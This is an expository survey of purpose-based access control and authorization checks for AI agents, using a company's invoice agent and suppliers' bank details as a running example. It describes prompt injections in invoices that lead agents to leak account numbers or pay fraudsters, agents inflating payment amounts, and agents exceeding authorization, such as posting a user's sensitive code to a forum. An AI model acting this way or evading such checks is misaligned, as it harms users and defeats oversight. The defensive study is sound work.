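Byun and colleagues arrange purposes in a tree, where each purpose is a more specific version of the one above it. The company could use this tree for its suppliers' bank details:

```
supplier administration
├── payment
│   ├── transfer
│   └── fraud checking
└── marketing
```

The label on the data, called the intended purpose, consists of a set A of allowed purposes and a set F of prohibited ones. The label on the request, called the access purpose, is a single purpose p from the tree. The compliance rule is:

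```
A*  =  the purposes in A and everything below them
F*  =  the purposes in F, everything below them and everything above them

the access complies  ⟺  p ∈ A*  and  p ∉ F*
```

A permission therefore extends down the tree, while a prohibition extends both down and up. If both apply, the prohibition overrides the permission. Three possible labels for the bank details give these results:

| Access purpose | Allow payment | Allow payment, prohibit fraud checking | Allow supplier administration, prohibit marketing |
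|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier administration | Refused | Refused | Refused |
| Payment | Granted | Refused | Granted |
| Transfer | Granted | Granted | Granted |
| Fraud checking | Granted | Refused | Granted |
| Marketing | Refused | Refused | Refused |

The first label is closest to R5. It allows fraud checking only because the company put fraud checking under payment in the tree. If the company had put the two side by side, the same label would not allow fraud checking. So whoever draws the tree also decides what "to pay suppliers" includes.

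The second label could suit a supplier that has refused consent to fraud checks by an outside firm. Fraud checking would inherit permission from payment, but the prohibition overrides it. The prohibition also extends up to payment, so nobody can get the data for a fraud check by giving payment as the purpose. To pay the supplier, the agent now has to request the data for "transfer". If the tree had no separate entry for transfers, the agent could not use the bank details and the supplier would go unpaid.

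The third label gives the same results as the first with the current tree. If the company adds "credit scoring" directly under supplier administration, the third label would allow it and the first would not. Since R5 contains the word "only", the company should use the first.

Any policy written with prohibitions can also be written with permissions alone. For example, allowing only "transfer" has the same effect as the second label. Byun and colleagues keep prohibitions because some policies are naturally negative, such as a rule against using children's data for marketing. A prohibition also guarantees that no permission on the same data can allow the prohibited use.

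Labels can also pass from a class of records to each record in it. *Purpose Based Access Control of Complex Data for Privacy Protection* (Byun, Bertino and Li, 2005) distinguishes weak labels, which a more specific label can override, from strong ones, which it can't. The company could put a weak label on all supplier records allowing their use for payment, and add the prohibition on fraud checking to one supplier's record. A strong label prohibiting marketing use of all supplier records would prevent an exception for any single supplier.

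### The cost of finer labels

A request gives its purpose in an extra clause at the end of a database query:

```
SELECT account_number FROM suppliers WHERE id = 418 FOR transfer
```

The system stores each set of purposes as a string of bits, so a check takes only two bitwise operations. With the second label above, the strings look like this:

```
            administration  payment  marketing  transfer  fraud checking
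A*                0            1         0          1            1
F*                1            1         0          0            1
request           0            0         0          1            0
```

The request shares a bit with A* and none with F*, so it complies. A request for "payment" would share a bit with both, so it would fail.

The company can attach labels to a whole table, a column, a row or a single cell. Suppose it has 100,000 suppliers, with ten fields and 200 bytes of data for each, and a query reads three fields of every record:

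| Label on | Checks | Extra storage per record |
|---|---|---|
| Table | 1 | None |
| Column | 3 | None |
| Row | 100,000 | 2 bytes |
| Cell | 300,000 | 20 bytes |

Byun and colleagues measured how much delay and storage purpose labels add, using artificial tables of 100,000 to a million rows. They set every label to allow every purpose, so the timings reflect the checks and not the removal of data. Labels on tables and columns add no significant delay, so the tests concentrated on row and cell labels. Queries took longer with cell labels than with row labels, and the gap widened as a query read more columns. Increasing the purpose tree from five purposes to 14 made little difference. In a table with very small rows, cell labels doubled the storage and slowed queries considerably. Indexes that stored the results of the checks in advance removed most of the delay, even with a million rows,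 but the system needs one index for each purpose.

R5 treats all suppliers alike, so a label on the column of account numbers is enough. The company needs row or cell labels only if individual suppliers have different terms.

With row or cell labels, the system adds the check to the query and leaves out any row that fails. It also checks fields that appear only in the query's conditions. Otherwise a query for the names of customers earning over 100,000 would reveal information about their incomes without listing them. Leaving out rows could mislead an agent, because an empty result looks as if the supplier had no bank details on file. With table or column labels, the system instead rejects the whole query if there is a mismatch, which an agent can recognise as a refusal.

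The approach is still in use. *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), a survey of privacy in AI agents, describes data warehouses that mask data according to the declared purpose of each access.

### How the system learns the purpose

The compliance rule is exact, but the system first has to determine the access purpose. The simplest method is to have the user declare it, as in the query above. Byun and colleagues' 2004 model depends on this method, though they acknowledge that it "requires complete trust on the users". A missing declaration is less of a problem, because the system then defaults to the most general purpose, which the first label does not allow. In ODRL, by contrast, a missing purpose could keep a prohibition from applying.

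Their 2005 model checks whether the user's role permits the declared purpose. In one example, members of an email marketing team may declare "service update" only if that is their assigned task, and only between 9 am and 5 pm. The company could similarly reserve "transfer" for the invoice agent, so that an agent that writes newsletters couldn't get bank details by claiming to pay someone. But the invoice agent could still declare "transfer" when it wasn't paying anyone.

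The system can also give each application a fixed purpose. This works for a program that does one thing, but Byun and colleagues point out that it doesn't work for a complex program that uses data for several purposes. An AI agent is an extreme case of such a program, but the tools it calls can be much simpler. If a payment tool takes an invoice number, looks up the account itself and sends the money, the agent never sees the account number and can't misuse it. This is probably the most reliable way to enforce R5. However, the agent can then no longer notice that a supplier's account has changed, so the company would need another tool for fraud checks.

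Finally, the system can infer the purpose from context. If an employee in the shipping department uses a shipping application during business hours to look up a customer's address, the purpose is almost certainly shipping. For the invoice agent, the best evidence that the purpose is payment might be an approved, unpaid invoice from the supplier. But if that invoice contains a prompt injection telling the agent to send the account number elsewhere, the context still suggests that the purpose is payment.

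Suppose the agent runs the query above twice. After the first query it pays supplier 418, and after the second it sends the account number to a data broker. The data's label, the declared purpose and the agent's role are the same both times. The rule checks only these, so it grants both requests.

The agent can use data for a different purpose even if its declaration was true when it made it. It could look up the number for a transfer, keep it in memory, and include it a week later in a supplier list for the marketing department. To address this, *Purpose IR* (2026) uses the user's purpose to limit what an agent may keep for later use.

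Purpose labels can therefore express R5 and block requests that declare another purpose. The log can't show whether the agent complied, because it records the declared purpose but not how the agent later used the data. The labels also don't define what it means to use data *for* a purpose. Later work defines this in terms of the agent's plan.

### Checking more than the declared purpose

*DelegateGuard* (Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues, 2026) includes a purpose hierarchy in the grants that agents pass to one another. Each grant also lists the data an agent may handle, the operations it may perform and the destinations it may send data to. An agent that declares a false purpose gains little, because the other limits still apply. If the payment service were the only permitted destination for account numbers, the agent couldn't send them to a data broker.

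This replaces the purpose with something the system can observe, but the two don't match exactly. Tran-Truong and colleagues prove that a check which ignores a message's content can't distinguish a proper message from an improper one sent to the same permitted destination. The protection also depends on the trusted component that writes the first grant. In a test, DelegateGuard blocked all 45 prohibited actions when the grant was minimal, but let 30 through after the researchers added one unnecessary outside destination.

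Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao (2026), in *AGENTCAP*, have the language model declare an "intent" with each tool call. Their policy for payments accepts two:

```
intent: [pay_bill, send_payment]
```

The declared intent "send payment" is accurate whether the money goes to a supplier or a fraudster. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao therefore call the declared intent "not a trusted assertion of benign behavior" and add a check on the recipient. AGENTCAP refuses a payment if the recipient's details come only from an untrusted source, such as a document the agent has read.

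On the AgentDojo benchmark, AGENTCAP reduced the attack success rate from 33.2% to zero with GPT-5.4 and from 45.6% to 5.1% with GPT-4o. It also blocked some legitimate calls, so the share of tasks completed without an attack fell by 7.2 percentage points with GPT-5.4 and 3.1 with GPT-4o. Some of the attacks that still succeeded used arguments or data fields that the policy writers hadn't marked for checking.

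### Intent-Governed Tool Authorization

Instead of relying on the agent's declaration, a system can derive the purpose from the user's request. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents*, place a gateway between the agent and its tools. For each request, the gateway issues a short-lived certificate listing what the request justifies. If the treasurer writes "Pay invoice 1187, 6,200 euros", a simplified certificate could look like this:

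```
request:     hash of the treasurer's message
valid for:   this user, this agent, this session
actions:     read, pay
resources:   invoice 1187 and its supplier's record
limit:       one payment of at most 6,200 euros
confidence:  0.87
handling:    ask the treasurer to confirm
expires:     10:30
```

A language model or a set of rules can draft the certificate, but only from the user's own message and trusted details about that message. Text from attachments, web pages, tool results or the agent's memory can't add permissions.

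The gateway uses the certificate twice. Before the agent plans its work, the gateway removes tools the request doesn't justify, such as one that exports all supplier records. When the agent calls one of the remaining tools, the gateway compares the action, the target and the amount with the certificate. It can then carry out the call, ask for confirmation, do a trial run, save a draft for review, ask the user to clarify the request, or refuse. It never carries out a high-risk or low-confidence action immediately.

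The company's standing policy continues to apply:

tools available under the certificate ⊆ tools available under the standing policy

A mistaken certificate therefore can't permit anything the standing policy denies, but it can permit more than the user asked for. The agent stays within the request only if the certificate is no broader than the request and the gateway doesn't underestimate the effects of a call.

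A certificate is narrower than a purpose label because it covers one invoice rather than all payments to suppliers. While the certificate is in force, the agent has no tool for emailing the account number. But the number may still be in the agent's memory when a later request justifies sending an email. Zhu and Wang acknowledge that a certificate doesn't prove that every later use of the data fits a purpose.

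Enforcement works well when the certificates are right. In their first large test, Zhu and Wang wrote the certificates themselves and used prepared tool calls for 176 tasks. The gateway rejected every call that didn't fit its certificate. Of the 102 legitimate requests, it completed 44, sent 44 for review and asked for clarification on 14. With the standing policy alone, it completed the same number and sent the other 58 for review.

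Language models were much less reliable at writing the certificates. Three open-weight models each drafted certificates for 55 requests. They identified the type of action in 73% to 85% of cases, but the correct resources in only 18% to 58%. For the treasurer's request, such a model would probably recognise a payment but might leave out the invoice number.

Zhu and Wang then had the same models write the certificates and plan the tool calls, in 306 runs. In 198 of these, the task involved an attack, an ambiguous request or a call that didn't match the request. The gateway carried out no unsafe action but accepted 40 unsafe drafts for a person to review. In 24 of them, the agent had increased an amount and the certificate had no limit strict enough to catch it. The other 16 described a harmful operation as creating a harmless record. A draft changes nothing by itself, but a busy reviewer may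 approve it.

The other 108 runs were legitimate tasks, and the agents completed none of them. They produced drafts in 36 runs, and in 67 the model wrote a call that the gateway couldn't accept. The absence of unsafe actions is therefore less impressive, because a gateway that refused everything would also have prevented them. Zhu and Wang didn't run the models under the standing policy alone, so the results don't show how much the certificates contributed.

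According to a reanalysis of the same runs, stricter rules for the limits in certificates could have stopped all 40 unsafe drafts, but they would also have reduced the legitimate drafts from 36 to 15. Zhu and Wang wrote these rules after studying the failures, so the rules may work less well on new tasks.

### IntentCap

Zheng, Zhang and Mao (2026), in *LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source*, also use a language model to draft short-lived grants, which they call leases. Their system, IntentCap, has a deterministic checker that examines where each part of a lease came from. Each source may supply only certain parts:

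| Source | What it may supply |
|---|---|
| The user's request | The goal, selected files or records, destinations and approvals |
| Workflow instructions | The procedure |
| Tool descriptions | The form of the call and the scope of its credentials |
| Documents, tool results and other data from the run | Observed values |

In Zheng and colleagues' example, a user asks an agent to extract tables from two PDF files, save them as spreadsheets and open one issue in a named GitHub repository. The model proposes a lease for opening the issue and has to point to the words in the user's request that name the repository. If hidden text in a PDF names a different repository, the request contains no such words, and the checker refuses the lease. The same check catches the error if the agent mistakes a table heading for the repository's name. The agent may still use text from the PDFs in the body of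 the issue. The lease expires once the agent has opened the issue.

A payment fits this scheme less well, because the treasurer names an invoice and not an account number. IntentCap lets data from another source fill a field like the account number only if the user has authorised a way to select that data. In the request, the treasurer would have to authorise something like "the account on file for this supplier".

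Zheng and colleagues tested the checker by replaying events from four existing benchmarks. It accepted no unsafe action in 3,746 security-sensitive events. To test whether separating sources mattered, they merged all four sources into one trusted source. The checker then accepted 3,593 of the 3,823 events it should have refused, or 94%, so most of the protection comes from keeping track of sources.

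The checker refused few legitimate actions. IntentCap covered all 3,813 legitimate reference actions in one set of tasks, and passed 2,554 of 2,556 further checks against known correct answers. These figures can't be fairly compared with the far worse ones for Zhu and Wang's gateway, because the tests differ too much. A reference action comes from the benchmark in the correct form, while most of the gateway's failures on legitimate tasks began with a badly written call from a live model. Zheng and colleagues leave three things to future work: attacks on complete agent runs, attackers who adapt to the defence, and the delay the checks cause.

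### When a model writes the label

Zhou and Zhang separate two requirements. A policy has to capture what the user permits, and the system has to enforce that policy. A privacy officer labels the column of account numbers once, and colleagues can review the label before anyone relies on it. A model that writes a certificate for every request has to interpret the user correctly each time, usually without review. The system then checks the agent's call just as exactly, but against the model's interpretation.

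That interpretation can be too broad, as with the missing limits that let through 24 of the unsafe drafts, or too narrow. Progent, which has a model write a policy for each task, reduced legitimate work only slightly in its developers' own tests. But when Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao ran it on AgentDojo with GPT-4o and no attacks, the agent completed 68% of tasks, compared with 78% under AGENTCAP, whose policies people had written in advance. Progent's policies often allowed only the argument values the model had anticipated from the task, so they blocked legitimate calls that used other values.

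IntentCap reduces interpretation by taking the user's authority from structured fields, such as selected files and named destinations. Ordinary requests are often less specific. Suppose the treasurer writes "Settle what we owe Keller", and the company has one overdue invoice from this supplier and three approved invoices that aren't due yet. If the model writes a certificate for all four and the treasurer meant only the overdue one, every payment will still pass the gateway's check against the certificate. A low confidence score would prompt a question to the treasurer first, but the score will be low only if the model recognises that the request is ambiguous.

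## Purpose defined by a plan

Purpose labels lack a definition of what makes an action for a purpose. *On the Semantics of Purpose Requirements in Privacy Policies* (Tschantz, Datta and Wing, 2011) proposes that an action is for a purpose if the agent chooses it while planning to achieve that purpose. *Formalizing and Enforcing Purpose Restrictions in Privacy Policies (Full Version)* (Tschantz, Datta and Wing, 2012) simplifies the audit method based on this definition and reports a survey of whether people use the word "purpose" in the same way.

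Their main example is a physician who works at a hospital and owns a private practice with a new technique for finding bone damage in X-rays. He X-rays a hospital patient and sends the patient's record to his practice. HIPAA, the US health privacy law, lets him do this for treatment but not for profit.

Tschantz and colleagues require that an action for treatment not be redundant. An action is redundant if the physician could leave it out, do everything else as before, and serve the purpose just as well. The action doesn't have to actually help treat the patient, since the physician sent the record for treatment even if the practice's test fails. The requirement is also weaker than necessity. If the physician could reach a diagnosis through either the referral or an MRI scan, neither is necessary, but whichever he chooses is for treatment.

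### The purpose as a reward

The definition needs a model of planning. Tschantz and colleagues use a Markov decision process, a standard model of decisions whose results are partly random. It has five parts:

```
S             the states the agent can be in
A             the actions, including "stop"
t(s, a)(s′)   the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′
r(s, a)       the reward: how well action a in state s serves the purpose
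γ             a discount between 0 and 1, applied once for every step of delay
```

The reward is a number because an agent can serve many purposes to a greater or lesser degree. A marketing department, for example, never finishes marketing. The value of an action is its own reward plus the discounted value of whatever can follow:

```
Q*(s, a)  =  r(s, a)  +  γ × Σ t(s, a)(s′) × V*(s′)     summed over s′
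V*(s)     =  the highest Q*(s, a) of any action a
```

A plan names one action for every state, and it is optimal if each of those actions has the highest value available.

In the physician's case, the X-ray is enough for a diagnosis with probability 0.9. Otherwise he needs his practice's test, which succeeds with probability 0.8. A diagnosis is worth 12, while taking an X-ray and sending a record are worth nothing in themselves. Tschantz and colleagues don't fix the discount. With γ = 0.9, the values are:

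```
X-ray suffices, diagnose at once:    12
X-ray suffices, send record first:   0.9 × 12                         = 10.8
X-ray doesn't suffice, send record:  0.9 × 0.8 × 12                   = 8.64
take the X-ray:                      0.9 × (0.9 × 12 + 0.1 × 8.64)    = 10.50
```

The optimal plan is to take the X-ray, diagnose if possible, and send the record only if the X-ray isn't enough. An unneeded referral delays the diagnosis by one step, which reduces its value from 12 to 10.8. Any discount below 1 gives the same ranking. In the model, a second opinion doesn't improve the diagnosis. If it raised the value of the diagnosis above 13.33, sending the record first would be optimal.

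The discount doesn't exclude every redundant action. Once the physician has made his diagnosis, he can't earn any more reward, so a plan that then sends the record is worth exactly as much as one that stops. Both plans are optimal, although sending the record that late doesn't help the patient. Tschantz and colleagues therefore discard an optimal plan if another optimal plan does the same things but stops sooner. They prove that this is equivalent to requiring every action except "stop" to have a value above zero.

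### Two logs

An auditor sees what the physician did but not how he planned it. The audit asks whether someone planning only for treatment could have produced the log. It checks that each step was possible, that no other action would have been worth more, and that the value was above zero unless the action was "stop". Here are the results for two logs:

| Step | Log 1: the X-ray suffices | Log 2: the X-ray doesn't suffice |
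|---|---|---|
| Take the X-ray | 10.50 (best: 10.50) | 10.50 (best: 10.50) |
| Send the record | 10.8 (best: 12) | 8.64 (best: 8.64) |
| Diagnose | 12 (best: 12) | 12 (best: 12) |
| Result | Violation | No violation found |

If the auditor's model is right, the first log proves a violation, because no optimal plan for treatment includes sending the record when the X-ray is enough.

The second log fits a plan for treatment, but the physician may still have sent the record for money. If each referral earns his practice 9 and he cares only about that income, sending the record is also the best action for profit. Tschantz and colleagues say he has "tenable deniability".

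They go further and say that the whole treatment plan is also optimal for profit, but this isn't true with the rewards they give. A physician interested only in profit would also send the record when the X-ray was enough, and he wouldn't make a diagnosis afterwards because it earns him nothing. With a small fee for each diagnosis, the second log would fit both purposes, though the complete plans would still differ. The argument still holds because the referral is the step in question, and it is optimal for both purposes.

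An auditor can therefore prove that somebody broke a rule of the form "only for treatment", but never that somebody followed it. For a rule of the form "not for profit", it is the other way round:

| Rule | No plan for the named purpose fits the log | Such a plan fits the log |
|---|---|---|
| Only for treatment | Proves a violation | Undecided |
| Not for profit | Proves compliance | Undecided |

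Tschantz and colleagues don't think this matters much for the first kind of rule, because the physician is "still doing the right things even if for the wrong reasons". For the second kind, they advise auditors to investigate only logs that fit a plan for the forbidden purpose but no plan for an allowed one.

Gaps in the log make violations harder to prove. The auditor has to consider every course of events that could have produced the log, and can prove a violation only if none of them fits the purpose. If the first log didn't record whether the X-ray was enough, it would look the same as the second. This is a practical problem for AI agents because, according to *Auditable Agents* (2026), existing tools often record errors, retries, approvals and handoffs between agents poorly or not at all.

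### What people mean by "purpose"

Earlier work on enforcing purposes mostly assumed that an action is for a purpose if it furthers that purpose. Tschantz and colleagues tested this assumption against their own definition in an online survey. Of the 207 people who completed it, they excluded 20 who got two or more of the eight factual questions wrong, leaving 187.

Participants read that a hospital shares patients' records with outside specialists only for the purpose of treatment. A case worker then makes a plan that includes sharing a record. In two of the four scenarios the worker's sole goal is to treat the patient, and in the other two it is to reduce the hospital's costs. The specialist's treatment either succeeds or fails. Participants said whether the worker had obeyed the policy:

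| Worker's goal | Treatment | Obeyed, if purpose means furthering | Obeyed, if purpose means planning | Answered yes | Answered no |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment | Succeeds | Yes | Yes | 97% | 2% |
| Treatment | Fails | No | Yes | 95% | 4% |
| Lower costs | Succeeds | Yes | No | 24% | 71% |
| Lower costs | Fails | No | No | 17% | 79% |

The two definitions give different results for the middle two rows, and in both rows a large majority of respondents agreed with the planning definition. Respondents answered similarly when asked directly whether the worker had shared the record for the purpose of treatment. In the four scenarios, 99%, 98%, 23% and 20% said yes.

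Neither definition explains the 17% who answered yes in the last row. Some participants' comments suggest a third view, that the worker complied because someone who was planning treatment would have done the same. The audit also checks for this, since it can't observe the plan itself. The survey couldn't test this view because the scenarios don't say whether sharing the record made sense as treatment. Tschantz and colleagues also acknowledge that every scenario described the worker's plan, which may have led participants to think about plans when they otherwise wouldn't have.

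Other research suggests that the planning definition is too lenient about harm. People tend to say that someone intended a bad side effect even if that person didn't act in order to cause it, a tendency philosophers call the Knobe effect. Under the planning definition, causing the side effect was not a purpose of the action.

### Reading the records of future patients

The same method can help an organisation write rules in advance. Tschantz and colleagues considered an organisation that stores medical records for a whole region and allows their use only for treatment. A physician with a free moment could read the record of someone who might become a patient, but studying medical literature instead would help with all patients rather than just one.

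They looked for the smallest benefit from reading a record at which the rule would allow it, measured in multiples of the benefit from studying. Apart from two unusual cases, the threshold depended almost entirely on who was likely to come next:

| Chance that this patient comes next | Chance that nobody comes | Approximate threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 18% | 82 |
| 1 in 100 | 3% | 98 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 5% | 9,540 |
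| 1 in 10,000 | 3% | 9,750 |

A short calculation gives nearly the same numbers. In the second row, studying helps with probability 0.97 and reading with probability 0.01, so reading has to help 97 times as much when it does. A large hospital could use this result to adopt a rule that physicians may read a record only if they have reason to think the patient is much more likely than average to need care.

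The computation was slow even for tiny models. With two patients and a physician who remembers the last two steps, the model has 64 states, and one audit took between 1.3 and 27 seconds on a laptop of the time. With three patients and three steps, it has 625 states, and an audit took between 261 seconds and 70 minutes. Finding a threshold took ten to twelve audits, so the slowest search lasted 12 hours. Tschantz and colleagues hadn't optimised the program, and a modern computer would be much faster. But with h patients and h remembered steps, the model has (h + 2)^(h + 1) states, or about 743 billion when h is 10.

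### Using information without a visible trace

The physician's referral appears in the log, but someone can also use information just by taking it into account. In 2013, Tschantz, Datta and Wing extended their analysis to such cases in *Purpose Restrictions on Information Use*. Their example is an advertising network that has promised not to use visitors' gender for marketing but may still look up records that include it for other reasons.

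The network can show one of three advertisements. The first is worth 9 if the visitor is a woman and 3 if the visitor is a man, the third is worth 3 and 9, and the second is worth 7 for everyone. Half of the visitors are women, and the discount is 0.9. If the database always contains the visitor's gender, the network's options have these values:

| Plan | Using gender | Ignoring gender |
|---|---|---|
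| Show the first or third advertisement at once | (9 + 3) / 2 = 6 | 6 |
| Show the second advertisement at once | 7 | 7 |
| Look up the visitor, then choose | 0.9 × 9 = 8.1 | 0.9 × 7 = 6.3 |

A network free to use gender looks up the visitor first. To find out what it should do under its promise, the auditor changes the model so that "the record says female" and "the record says male" count as the same observation. The lookup is then useless for choosing an advertisement, and the best plan is to show everyone the second one. (The model is a *partially observable* Markov decision process, in which the agent doesn't know the current state and has to estimate it from what it observes.)

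This gives two definitions of compliance. The stricter one, which Tschantz and colleagues call cognitive, requires the network to use the altered model when it chooses its plan. The behaviourist definition, which is the only one an auditor can check, requires just that the network's actions match a plan that is optimal in that model.

The difference matters when two plans are equally good. Suppose the second advertisement comes in two equally effective versions and the network has to look up every visitor anyway. The network could show one version to women and the other to men. Each choice would match an optimal plan, so the network would pass the audit even though it was using gender. Tschantz and colleagues conclude that the choice of version must serve some purpose other than marketing, because it doesn't improve the marketing. An auditor could detect this use of gender by comparing how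 the network treats men and women over many visits.

### Bank details and the reward for paying

R5 lets the invoice agent use suppliers' bank details only to pay suppliers. To apply the account, the company could give a reward of 10 for paying an approved invoice and nothing for any other action. With γ = 0.9, the audit gives these results:

| Log | Decisive step | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Look up the account, pay, stop | None | No violation found |
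| Look up, send the number to a data broker, pay | Sending is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, but paying at once is worth 10 | Violation |
| Look up, pay, send the number to a broker | Sending is worth 0 | Violation |
| Look up with no invoice to pay | The lookup is worth 0 | Violation |

A purpose label would have allowed all four lookups if the agent declared the right purpose. Because the audit excludes redundant actions, it also catches the third log, where the agent pays first and leaks the number later.

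R5 restricts only how the agent uses bank details. In this simple model, telling the treasurer about a payment is also worth nothing, so the audit would report a violation for a message that R4 requires. The auditor therefore has to audit only the steps that use the details, and it isn't always obvious which ones do. Suppose the agent also decides which suppliers to ask for a discount and favours those whose bank suggests they are short of cash. The auditor could treat all bank details as the same observation, as with gender, and compare the agent's choices with the best plan for getting discounts. The auditor would need a second model for this, with its own reward, and another for every other purpose the agent might have.

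A fraud check shows how much depends on the numbers. Suppose that 2% of the accounts on file belong to fraudsters, a reliable check takes one step, and paying a fraudster costs L:

```
pay at once:   0.98 × 10 − 0.02 × L   =  9.8 − 0.02 L
check first:   0.9 × 0.98 × 10        =  8.82
```

Checking is better only if L is greater than 49. Below that threshold, the audit finds that an agent that checked an account for fraud wasn't using the account to pay a supplier. If γ is 0.99 instead of 0.9, the threshold falls from 49 to 4.9. R5 doesn't specify the cost of fraud or of a delay, but these costs determine whether a fraud check counts as part of paying suppliers.

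The verdict on sending the number to a broker before paying is much more robust. It holds for any positive reward for paying and any discount below 1, as long as the broker does nothing to help the payment. A rough model can therefore detect obvious misuse, but judging cases that people would argue about requires a model with accurate values.

Getting those numbers requires describing what each action can lead to and how good each result is for the company. The reward would have to cover late payments, fraud, important suppliers and the benefit of keeping cash for longer. A reward that covers all this is the company's objective for its payments, including much of what R8 leaves to the agent's judgement. Defining the purpose precisely is therefore about as hard as defining the objective. A company that had defined it could use the same reward function to decide which invoices to pay and when.

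A mistaken reward function also produces mistaken purposes. The two unusual cases in the medical-records experiment came from models in which treating a patient without preparation was worth very little. The optimal plan in those models had the physician read records while a patient was waiting, so under the definition that reading was for treatment.

Tschantz and colleagues suggest that organisations may do better to use purpose as a guide for writing more practical rules. A hospital could forbid physicians to refer patients to their own practices, or require a second opinion first. It could use the planning account to judge how well the rule serves its purpose. For R5, the rule could require the agent to pay through a tool that never shows it the account number.

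Jafari (2013), in *Modelling and Enforcing Purpose in Privacy Policies*, defines purposes over workflows, the sequences of tasks in a business process, instead of using reward functions. A monitor can then enforce the rule while the work is going on, and a simple version runs on XACML. This approach takes the plans as given, as does related work by Jafari and others, according to Tschantz and colleagues, whose own method can justify plans. So someone at the company would still have to decide whether a fraud check belongs in the payment workflow.

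### Several purposes at once

The basic account assumes that the agent has one purpose at a time. Tschantz and colleagues can extend it to an agent that considers its purposes one after another. For example, Yahoo had promised not to contact children for marketing. Suppose it renames its games site because the new name is easier to market. It then writes to all users, including children, so that they can update their bookmarks. In their view, Yahoo has kept its promise, because it wrote to the children for customer service after it had chosen the name for marketing.

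An action's purpose is harder to determine when the agent weighs several purposes together. A man in Philadelphia has a business meeting in New York and an invitation to lecture at a conference in Washington. Driving is cheaper than flying, but he doesn't have time to drive to both, so he flies to both. The conference has agreed to pay only for travel that is solely for the lecture. Without the meeting he would have driven to Washington, so the conference can argue that his flight there was partly for the meeting. His employer can reply that the meeting was in New York, so he didn't fly to Washington to attend it.

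One possible test is to ask whether he would still have flown if he had ignored one of the two events. He wouldn't have, whichever event he ignored, so by this test, both flights serve both purposes. The conference would then have as much reason to pay for the New York flight as for the Washington one, which seems wrong. Tschantz and colleagues leave the problem open.

This limit applies fully to an AI agent. The invoice agent has to pay on time, stay within the daily limit and serve the company's interest, often with a single action. If it looks up a supplier's account both to pay an invoice and to see whether the supplier has moved its business abroad, the definition doesn't determine whether it has complied with R5.

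### Agents that don't plan optimally

People rarely find the best plan, so the audit can wrongly flag someone who honestly pursued the right purpose but planned badly. Under a "not for" rule, it can clear someone who pursued the forbidden purpose badly. Tschantz and colleagues accept that their account sets too high a standard for people, but note that a false accusation at least shows where a person's planning could improve.

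Language models don't reliably find the best plan either. An agent might look up the same account twice because it lost track of the first result, and the audit would report this redundant step in the same way as a leak. The audit also assumes that an agent always does the same thing in the same state. If a log shows two different actions in one state, Tschantz and colleagues' algorithm reports a violation, even if both actions were equally good. Language models usually choose their output partly at random, so an agent could fail this check without an improper purpose.

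An auditor may also find a violation because the auditor and the agent had different models of the environment. Suppose a prompt injection convinces the agent that a supplier has a new account, and the agent pays a fraudster. The agent planned to pay the supplier, so under the definition it used the bank details for the permitted purpose and complied with R5, even though the company lost its money. An auditor who knew the account was false and assumed the agent knew too would conclude that the agent had violated R5.

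### Is a stated plan evidence of purpose?

AI agents often write out a plan before they act. Tschantz and colleagues suggest that an auditor with enough authority could make an agent state its purpose, or hand over its model of the environment, and then check whether its actions fit. This can expose a false explanation, for example if the agent says it looked up supplier 418's account to pay an invoice but the log shows that the supplier had no unpaid invoice. If the agent states its purpose, the auditor also doesn't have to test every purpose it might have had.

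If the actions do fit the plan, the auditor still can't tell what the agent's purpose was, as with the physician's second log. That log is consistent with both the physician's stated reason for the referral, getting a diagnosis, and the profit motive. The model also writes the plan itself, as it does the intents that AGENTCAP's developers decided not to trust. The plan is good evidence of the agent's purpose only if it guides the agent's choices. The company could test this by changing the plan and seeing whether the actions change with it.

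With an AI agent, the company can also create situations that the log doesn't contain. The best action for treatment differs from the best action for profit when the X-ray is enough, but a hospital has to wait for such a patient. The company can run a copy of its agent in a test system with no unpaid invoices and an offer from a data broker, and see whether the copy looks up any accounts.

It can also change the bank details between runs and check whether anything besides the payment's destination changes. This tests for what computer scientists call noninterference, which means that a system behaves the same way whenever its inputs differ only in protected information. Tschantz and colleagues prove that any agent meeting their cognitive definition has this property. They couldn't assume that an auditor could rerun the system, since the system might be a person. A company can often rerun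 its own agent, but it would need many runs to separate the effect of the bank details from random variation, and the agent might behave differently if it recognised the test.

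## Instructions in ordinary language: AuthorizationBench

A test system can also show whether an agent follows its instructions when nothing stops it from breaking them. Most agents learn what they should do from ordinary prose, such as a user's message, but their tools allow much more than the prose asks for. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces AuthorizationBench, a benchmark that measures how often agents go beyond what a user authorised. It tests how an agent behaves within the access it has, which Wei and Xiong's AGAC model leaves to alignment.

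### The contract behind each task

Every task has a contract A with three parts:

```
A = (I, C, O)

I   the instruction, in ordinary language
C   completion criteria, any one of which is enough
O   actions outside the authorisation

the agent completes the task     ⟺  the run satisfies some c in C
the agent exceeds its authority  ⟺  the run contains some o in O
```

The agent sees the instruction but not the other two parts. In one case, a user asks an agent to diagnose a compilation error and allows it to consult a forum. The agent posts a reply containing sensitive code from the user's account, then reports the correct fix. Although it completes the task, it exceeds its authority, because the user never authorised it to post. It would have exceeded its authority even if the reply had revealed nothing.

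The treasurer could give the invoice agent a similar task: "Find out why invoice 1187 is still unpaid." A correct explanation would complete the task, and O could include writing to the supplier. The agent has a messaging tool because R4 requires it to notify the treasurer, so it could easily write to the supplier too.

Zhang and colleagues started with 44 documented cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions. The cases came from news reports, online forums, legal and policy documents, and research papers. They turned each case into a task and produced 242 variations by changing the setting, the stakes or the pressure on the agent, for a total of 286 tasks. These cover ten domains, including finance, travel and health care.

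The pressure is whatever might lead an agent to exceed its authorization, and the benchmark has 14 kinds. Five come from the user's own instructions or settings, such as a vague request or an old instruction that no longer applies. Nine come from the surroundings, such as an urgent item next to the assigned work, or a proper procedure that takes more steps than a shortcut. Only two of the 14, a planted command and a forged approval, are malicious.

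The test environment doesn't block the forbidden actions, but the agent can always finish the task without them. A language model plays the user. It doesn't watch the agent, but it answers the agent's questions and refuses any proposal that appears in O.

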